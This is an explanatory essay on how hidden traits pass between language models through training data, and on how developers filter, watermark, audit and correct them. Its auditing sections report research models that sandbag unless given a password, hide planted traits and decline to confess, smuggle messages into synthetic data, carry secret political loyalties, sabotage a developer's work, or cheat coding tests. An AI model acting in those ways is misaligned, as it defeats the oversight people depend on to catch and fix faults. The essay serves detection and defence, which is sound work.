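Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 accurate biographies of nurses, 900 of them about women. A filter that checks each biography separately cannot detect this skew. A developer who counts the biographies by gender can correct it by dropping 800 of those about women or by giving each one about a man nine times the weight. But these methods correct only the skews that someone thought to measure.

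Some skews are too obscure for anyone to think of. Aden-Ali and colleagues used the scoring method described earlier to choose examples from a preference dataset that contained no Spanish, and a student trained on them answered in Spanish. They explain this with a simple approximation that treats a model's response to each example, and each possible behaviour, as a list of numbers. Under this approximation, most examples correlate very slightly with behaviours they have nothing to do with.

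Suppose each selected example pushes the model towards Spanish by 0.01 units on average, with a random variation of about 1 unit in either direction. Nobody could detect the push in one example. Over 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 100 units. The random variation also adds up to about 100 units, because most of it cancels out. Over a million examples, the push totals 10,000 units and the random variation only about 1,000.

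### Signals with no visible content

A filter that reads text can fail completely to stop subliminal learning, as it did when student models learned to prefer owls from filtered numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, found the same with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded paraphrases that contained words related to the animal, as well as any that another model scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness.

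A student trained on paraphrases from the model that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls could be due to chance. Even after training on paraphrases of insults, such as the claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies", the student chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than its control.

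Other ways of changing the data work better. Schrodi and colleagues mostly suppressed the transfer of hidden preferences by rewording the prompts in the number data, even when the biased teacher did the rewording. This doesn't contradict the dolphin result, because the paraphrases in the dolphin experiment were the answers that the student learned to write, not the prompts. The neutral model in that experiment paraphrased only clean sentences, so the experiment didn't test whether a clean model could remove a hidden signal by rewriting a biased model's text.

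Mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers also mostly suppressed transfer, even though both teachers had the same preference. Hidden signals rarely pass between model families, so Gemma's share of the data probably diluted the signal from the Qwen teacher. Mixing wouldn't help against a trait that every source carries openly, just as a mixed diet doesn't help when every food contains the contaminant.

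A more precise method is to ignore the few tokens that carry the signal. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes teachers biased towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Divergence tokens are the points where teachers with different biases would write different things. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving these tokens out cut the transferred bias to a quarter, which was too small to distinguish from noise. To find them, a developer must compare the teacher with versions that have other biases, which requires access to the teacher and some idea of which traits to look for.

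### Screening data with a model

A model's internal activity can reveal what a text is about. To find medical tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They picked 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually strong. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens where any of the features was active. Running this on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on the labels.

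Hidden signals are harder to screen for because each example carries so little of the signal. When Liu and colleagues scored number sequences, for instance, the scores were reliable only for large groups of sequences. A developer could therefore drop the highest-scoring groups, but would again have to guess the trait, and would also need a model closely related to the student.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to screen a dataset without guessing the trait in advance. They look for the system prompt s that gives the lowest value of

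loss = average of −log P(answer | question, s)

over the dataset, where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. If a model wrote the answers under a hidden prompt such as "You love cats", that prompt should in theory fit them better than any other.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first adjusts 128 lists of numbers, which take the place of a system prompt, until they fit the data well. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words, building the text one sentence at a time and keeping the sentences that fit the data best. On number data from four animal-loving teachers, SALVE's prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods never named it, but an earlier method that also asks the model to put a numerical prompt into words did so in 17 of 20. The average loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt and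 0.437 with SALVE's.

SALVE also identified the trait in some datasets that had no effect on a student under the usual training. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the student, models that had seemed unaffected began to pick up traits. So a dataset that passes a trial run can still pass on a trait under a different training recipe.

SALVE describes a whole dataset, not its individual documents, so the practical response to a bad result is to reject the dataset, which would reduce the step factor from that teacher to zero. The theory also assumes that one prompt underlies all the answers, so it suits data from a single teacher much better than a web crawl.

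### Tracing text to its source

A developer who knows which model wrote each document can remove everything written by a teacher model with an unwanted trait, even without knowing how the trait passes to other models. Companies can keep such records for their own synthetic data. To identify their models' text after its release, they can use a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the writing.

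In a typical watermarking scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary the model slightly favours at each step. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves. If 600 of 1,000 do, when chance would give about 500, the excess is more than six standard deviations.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a student model fine-tuned on watermarked text reproduces traces of the watermark in its own output, which identify the source of the training data with high confidence. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the test works even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of such a strong result by chance.

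*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that student models can learn to write watermarked text themselves, but lose this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. A lineage could therefore lose its watermark and keep an unwanted trait, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that the data were clean.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method to help copyright holders prove that a developer used their text. The method adds to their documents plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. If a model can later state facts about it, the model has probably trained on those passages. The passages are harder for a filter to spot than odd strings of characters, but they mark only the documents they are added to, whereas a statistical watermark marks everything a model writes.

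None of this helps much with ordinary web text. Many models add no watermark, only someone with the right key can check for one, and people edit and combine model output. Without a watermark, tracing training text to its source is difficult in most realistic situations. Even when detection software correctly flags AI text, it may not identify the model.

A page's archive date is more dependable. A crawl from before 2022 contains almost no chatbot text, though a model trained only on it would have no information about later events. The crawl also contains older human errors such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

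### What filtering costs

Every filter removes some useful text. Suppose one document in a thousand contains the contaminant, and a filter catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Out of a million documents, it removes 900 contaminated documents and 9,990 clean ones. That may be worthwhile for a tenfold reduction in contaminated documents, but more than nine tenths of the removed documents are harmless.

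Adding a classifier to a word list can reduce the number of harmless documents removed. O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged 9.4% of documents in the last stage of training, but a classifier that read the flagged documents judged nearly half of them acceptable. A classifier that scores well in tests may still fail to improve a filter. The best one in trials by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic scored 0.96 out of 1 on test documents that a model had written. When they added it to their filter as a further step and trained a model on the result, harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

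The value of the text that filters remove depends on how much computing power a developer has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five common quality filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million weights or more did best on the unfiltered sample when they were trained for long enough.

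Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens could start to beat training on the text kept by a widely used filter at about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations. That is roughly 700 times the amount needed to train a model with a trillion weights once on the full crawl. Filters for a single trait usually remove much less text than these quality filters do, so they should reduce performance less. The experiment mainly measured how well models predict ordinary text, with some standard question-answering tests, and a model could do well on both and still pick up an unwanted trait.

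A filter can also unintentionally make a trait more common, by removing more of the answers that lack it. Suppose a filter against rudeness keeps 80% of flattering answers but only 60% of the others, because some blunt answers seem rude. If each student copies the filtered answers perfectly, the odds of flattery rise by a third in each generation, and flattery goes from 10% of answers to 32% after five generations.

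The same can happen when the answers contain nothing but numbers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. The researchers prompted a judge model to love cats, then labelled the continuation whose probability rose most under that prompt as better and the one whose probability rose least as worse. After preference training on these pairs, the student favoured cats more than a control did. The shift was about 84% as large as the one from training on numbers written by a cat-loving model. When the researchers swapped the labels, the student's preference for cats fell below the control's.

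In some cases, a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect. A developer who uses the latest model in a lineage to filter data for the next can therefore pass on that model's traits, even if it writes none of the data. Magistrali and colleagues used copies of the same model as student and judge, so a filter model from another family might not pass on a hidden preference like this. It could still favour any visible habits that the two families share.

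## Can a trait be found in a model and removed before it teaches the next?

A fish can excrete a chemical or break it down without anyone detecting it, but a developer usually has to find a trait before correcting it. Elimination in a lineage of models therefore depends on audits, which are investigations of a model for unwanted behaviour. If an audit catches a trait half the time and correction then removes 90% of it, 55% of the trait is left on average, and a step factor that would otherwise be 0.9 falls to about 0.5.

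That average assumes that each audit independently has a 50% chance of catching a trait, which would give the trait about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through ten audits in a row. But a developer who runs the same audit on every generation will probably keep missing any trait it missed the first time. The audit also has to come before the model writes training data, because correcting the model later doesn't change the text it has already written.

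### Three ways to look

The simplest audit tests behaviour by giving the model questions or tasks and reading its answers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company did this before releasing Claude Opus 4, looking for flattery and hidden goals, among other things. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard tests cover only what their designers thought of, so they miss unexpected changes.

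An auditor can also read a model's internal activity, which can reveal a trait that its answers don't. For example, Vo and colleagues got positive probe readings from models that never mentioned owls under an empty prompt.

A developer who has saved an earlier copy of the model can also compare it with the current one, since the two differ only by the training in between. Biologists can't do this with a wild fish, because a fish from a clean lake is a different animal with a different history.

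### Games with planted traits

Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a trait in a model and asking people who don't know what the trait is to find it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. One claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. The researchers then trained the model to hide what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams worked out that the model was pursuing high scores.

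A game run by the UK AI Security Institute and others went much worse for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right, still fewer than coin tosses would on average.

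Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. The company uses its Claude models to generate training data for later ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could damage its successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

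Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model. They used two ways to plant each behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

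| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers with openings chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the audited model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more effectively not to confess.

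One of the 14 behaviours is especially relevant to lineages. The model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it appears to be generating synthetic data. The messages could end up in its students' training data, yet an auditor who held ordinary conversations with the model would probably never see them.

These success rates may not carry over to traits that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves traces that could make planted behaviours easier to find than diffuse ones. But models aren't trained to hide most accidental traits, which may make them easier to find. OpenAI's models, for example, did not hide their references to goblins.

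### When nobody knows the trait

A researcher who has planted a love of owls in a model can test for it with twenty questions about animals. An auditor who doesn't know the trait has to consider politics, medical advice, coding habits and everything else. Suppose the auditor tests for 1,000 possible traits, and each test gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If the model has one of those traits, the auditor will get about ten false alarms along with the real one. If the model's trait isn't among the 1,000, all the alarms will be false.

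Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances, and varied how much the auditor knew. Five questioning methods never exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the circumstances. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best result was five successes in 30 attempts (17%). A model that read samples of the training data did pick out the planted examples, although less precisely when they were rarer.

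Evidence helps only if the auditor can work out what it means. In *AuditBench*, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed unusual activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditing agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. *AuditBench* argues that the hard part is coming up with a good hypothesis, because checking one is easy.

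### Subtracting the ancestor

Comparing a model with its clean ancestor narrows the search because it removes everything the two have in common. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with the scores that models give each possible next token:

change in score = score in the later model − score in the ancestor

They give both models the same ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then find the tokens that appear most often in these lists.

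On a public replication of the model with 52 false claims, the top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the claims is about. At least a third of the claims had a related token. Evidence of other claims appeared only with other text. Spanish passages, for example, produced words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate, but would still have to discover what the model did with recipes.

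Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method for hidden traits that pass through unrelated data. A suspect teacher writes datasets for several tasks, such as continuing lists of numbers and summarizing news. The auditor trains a separate copy of the clean model on each dataset and records how its weights change. Each task needs different skills, but the teacher's trait should leave much the same mark every time. The method estimates the trait's direction as

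û ∝ S<sup>−1</sup> × (average weight change)

where S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose four students move 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units in the direction of the trait, and 1, 1, 9 and 9 units in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.3 for the skill.

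In tests with animal preferences, subtracting the estimated direction from a student's weight change removed the preference with little effect on the task. Subtracting several times that amount made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the auditor could learn what the trait was without guessing it first. Egan and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only animal preferences. The method also returns a direction even when no trait exists, and it works only if the trait passes in much the same way through every task.

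*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying hidden traits from a single student's weight change, without the training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers have tested weight-based and activation-based methods on different models with different measures, so it isn't clear which works best. It may also be hard to attribute a difference between two models to the fine-tuning itself, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses.

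### How the trait's route limits the audit

The same audit can work very well for one trait and fail for another in the same model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) attributes this to the route each trait takes through the network.

A language model's output layer has a row of numbers for each token, and tokens with similar rows tend to become more or less likely together. Madl trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for every token except the name of a brand that the teacher favoured. The teacher also gave higher probabilities to tokens with rows similar to the name's. Learning those probabilities raised the students' probability for the name itself to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level.

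This kind of trait is easy to find after training. Madl compared students with clean models trained in the same way and ranked tokens by how abnormally their probability had risen. The favoured token was in the top five for all 32 students in each of two model families. Removing the part of that token's row that overlapped with its neighbours' rows cut the leaked preference almost to zero without harming the model's general predictions.

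Finding the trait before training was much harder. Madl calculated a score he calls coverage:

coverage = cos(student's first training step, teacher's total weight change)

The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a small network for recognizing digits, coverage predicted transfer almost perfectly. In a language model, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07 when the student started from separately trained weights, but the student still picked up the preference for a word just as fully. A developer relying on the low coverage would have wrongly judged that student safe.

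Flattery took a different route, mainly through the student's inner layers. Madl measured it as the rise in agreement with false claims minus the rise in agreement with true ones, so that a general habit of saying yes would cancel out. He hid the words for agreeing and correcting from the training target, but a student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. The flattery remained when he combined the student's inner layers with the original output layer, but almost disappeared when he combined the original inner layers with the student's output layer.

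The search for abnormal tokens detected a change in the flattering student, but editing the flagged tokens made no difference. Four kinds of audit failed to identify the flattery in two model families because the auditors did not know which trait to look for. Madl could still measure it by testing the student with false claims. The experiment also favored flattery, because the training prompts contained factual claims for the student to agree with.

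### Correcting the model

The most common remedy is corrective fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good behaviour. Much of the evidence on whether it works comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants a behaviour by adding examples to the training data.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours survived this training, including leaking the contents of a prompt. The one that did not survive was answering harmful requests in response to a trigger phrase.

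Later results are mixed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), simulated safety training greatly weakened planted behaviours. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a behaviour planted during fine-tuning, in models of three sizes. But in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 mathematics examples left a planted behaviour working more than half the time and made the model worse at reasoning.

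Ordinary tendencies from pretraining can also survive later training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same later training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, many of them about safety. Models whose pretraining included stories about well-behaved AI systems still behaved better than the others. A bad tendency might last just as long, so a developer can't assume the next round of safety training will remove a trait, and needs to test for it again afterwards.

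Training can sometimes correct a trait that no one has detected, much as excretion can remove an undetected pollutant. In the game with underperforming models, training on a single correct answer from a test restored full performance on that test every time, while training on other tasks didn't. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for any model that might be underperforming. It couldn't show which models had been holding back, though, because it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been.

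Unlearning has the narrower aim of making a model lose a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour. Done superficially, it may leave the ability in place and teach the model to hide it. Taylor and colleagues list this as one way underperformance could arise by accident. Trying to remove a hidden preference without knowing what it is can do even more harm. When Madl tried to even out the whole output layer, the model's perplexity rose from about 26 to more than 40,000 before the preference faded.

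### Starting again

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Returning to a checkpoint from before the trait appeared removes everything the model has learned since, including traits nobody has noticed. If the trait persists once it appears, a developer with 1,000 checkpoints can find the first affected one by testing about ten, halving the range each time. This search requires a test for the trait, so choosing the right checkpoint still depends on the audit.

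Discarding the model and everything trained on its output is the most complete remedy, but the developer loses more with every generation that passes before the trait is found. If a trait enters the second model of a lineage and is found in the fifth, the developer loses four models, along with their useful improvements. GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins was harmless, and instructing the model not to mention them was much cheaper than training a new one.

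Restarting from an ancestor fails if the developer keeps the contaminated data, because the clean model will pick up the trait again. It also fails if the ancestor has the trait, in which case the developer would need an older ancestor or a model from another source. Comparing the two models would not reveal a trait they share, because subtracting one from the other cancels it. Even a successful restart leaves copies of the contaminated output in other companies' datasets and on the web.

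A developer with a clean checkpoint and clean data can replace a contaminated model in one training run. Food chains are harder to correct. Researchers track pollutants in birds' eggs and governments ban the worst chemicals, but a ban leaves the existing pollution in sediment and animals, where it can remain for decades, and nobody can replace every fish in a lake with a clean one.

That advantage in speed and completeness helps only once someone knows there is a problem to fix. At Clear Lake, the third treatment came after the grebes had begun to die.
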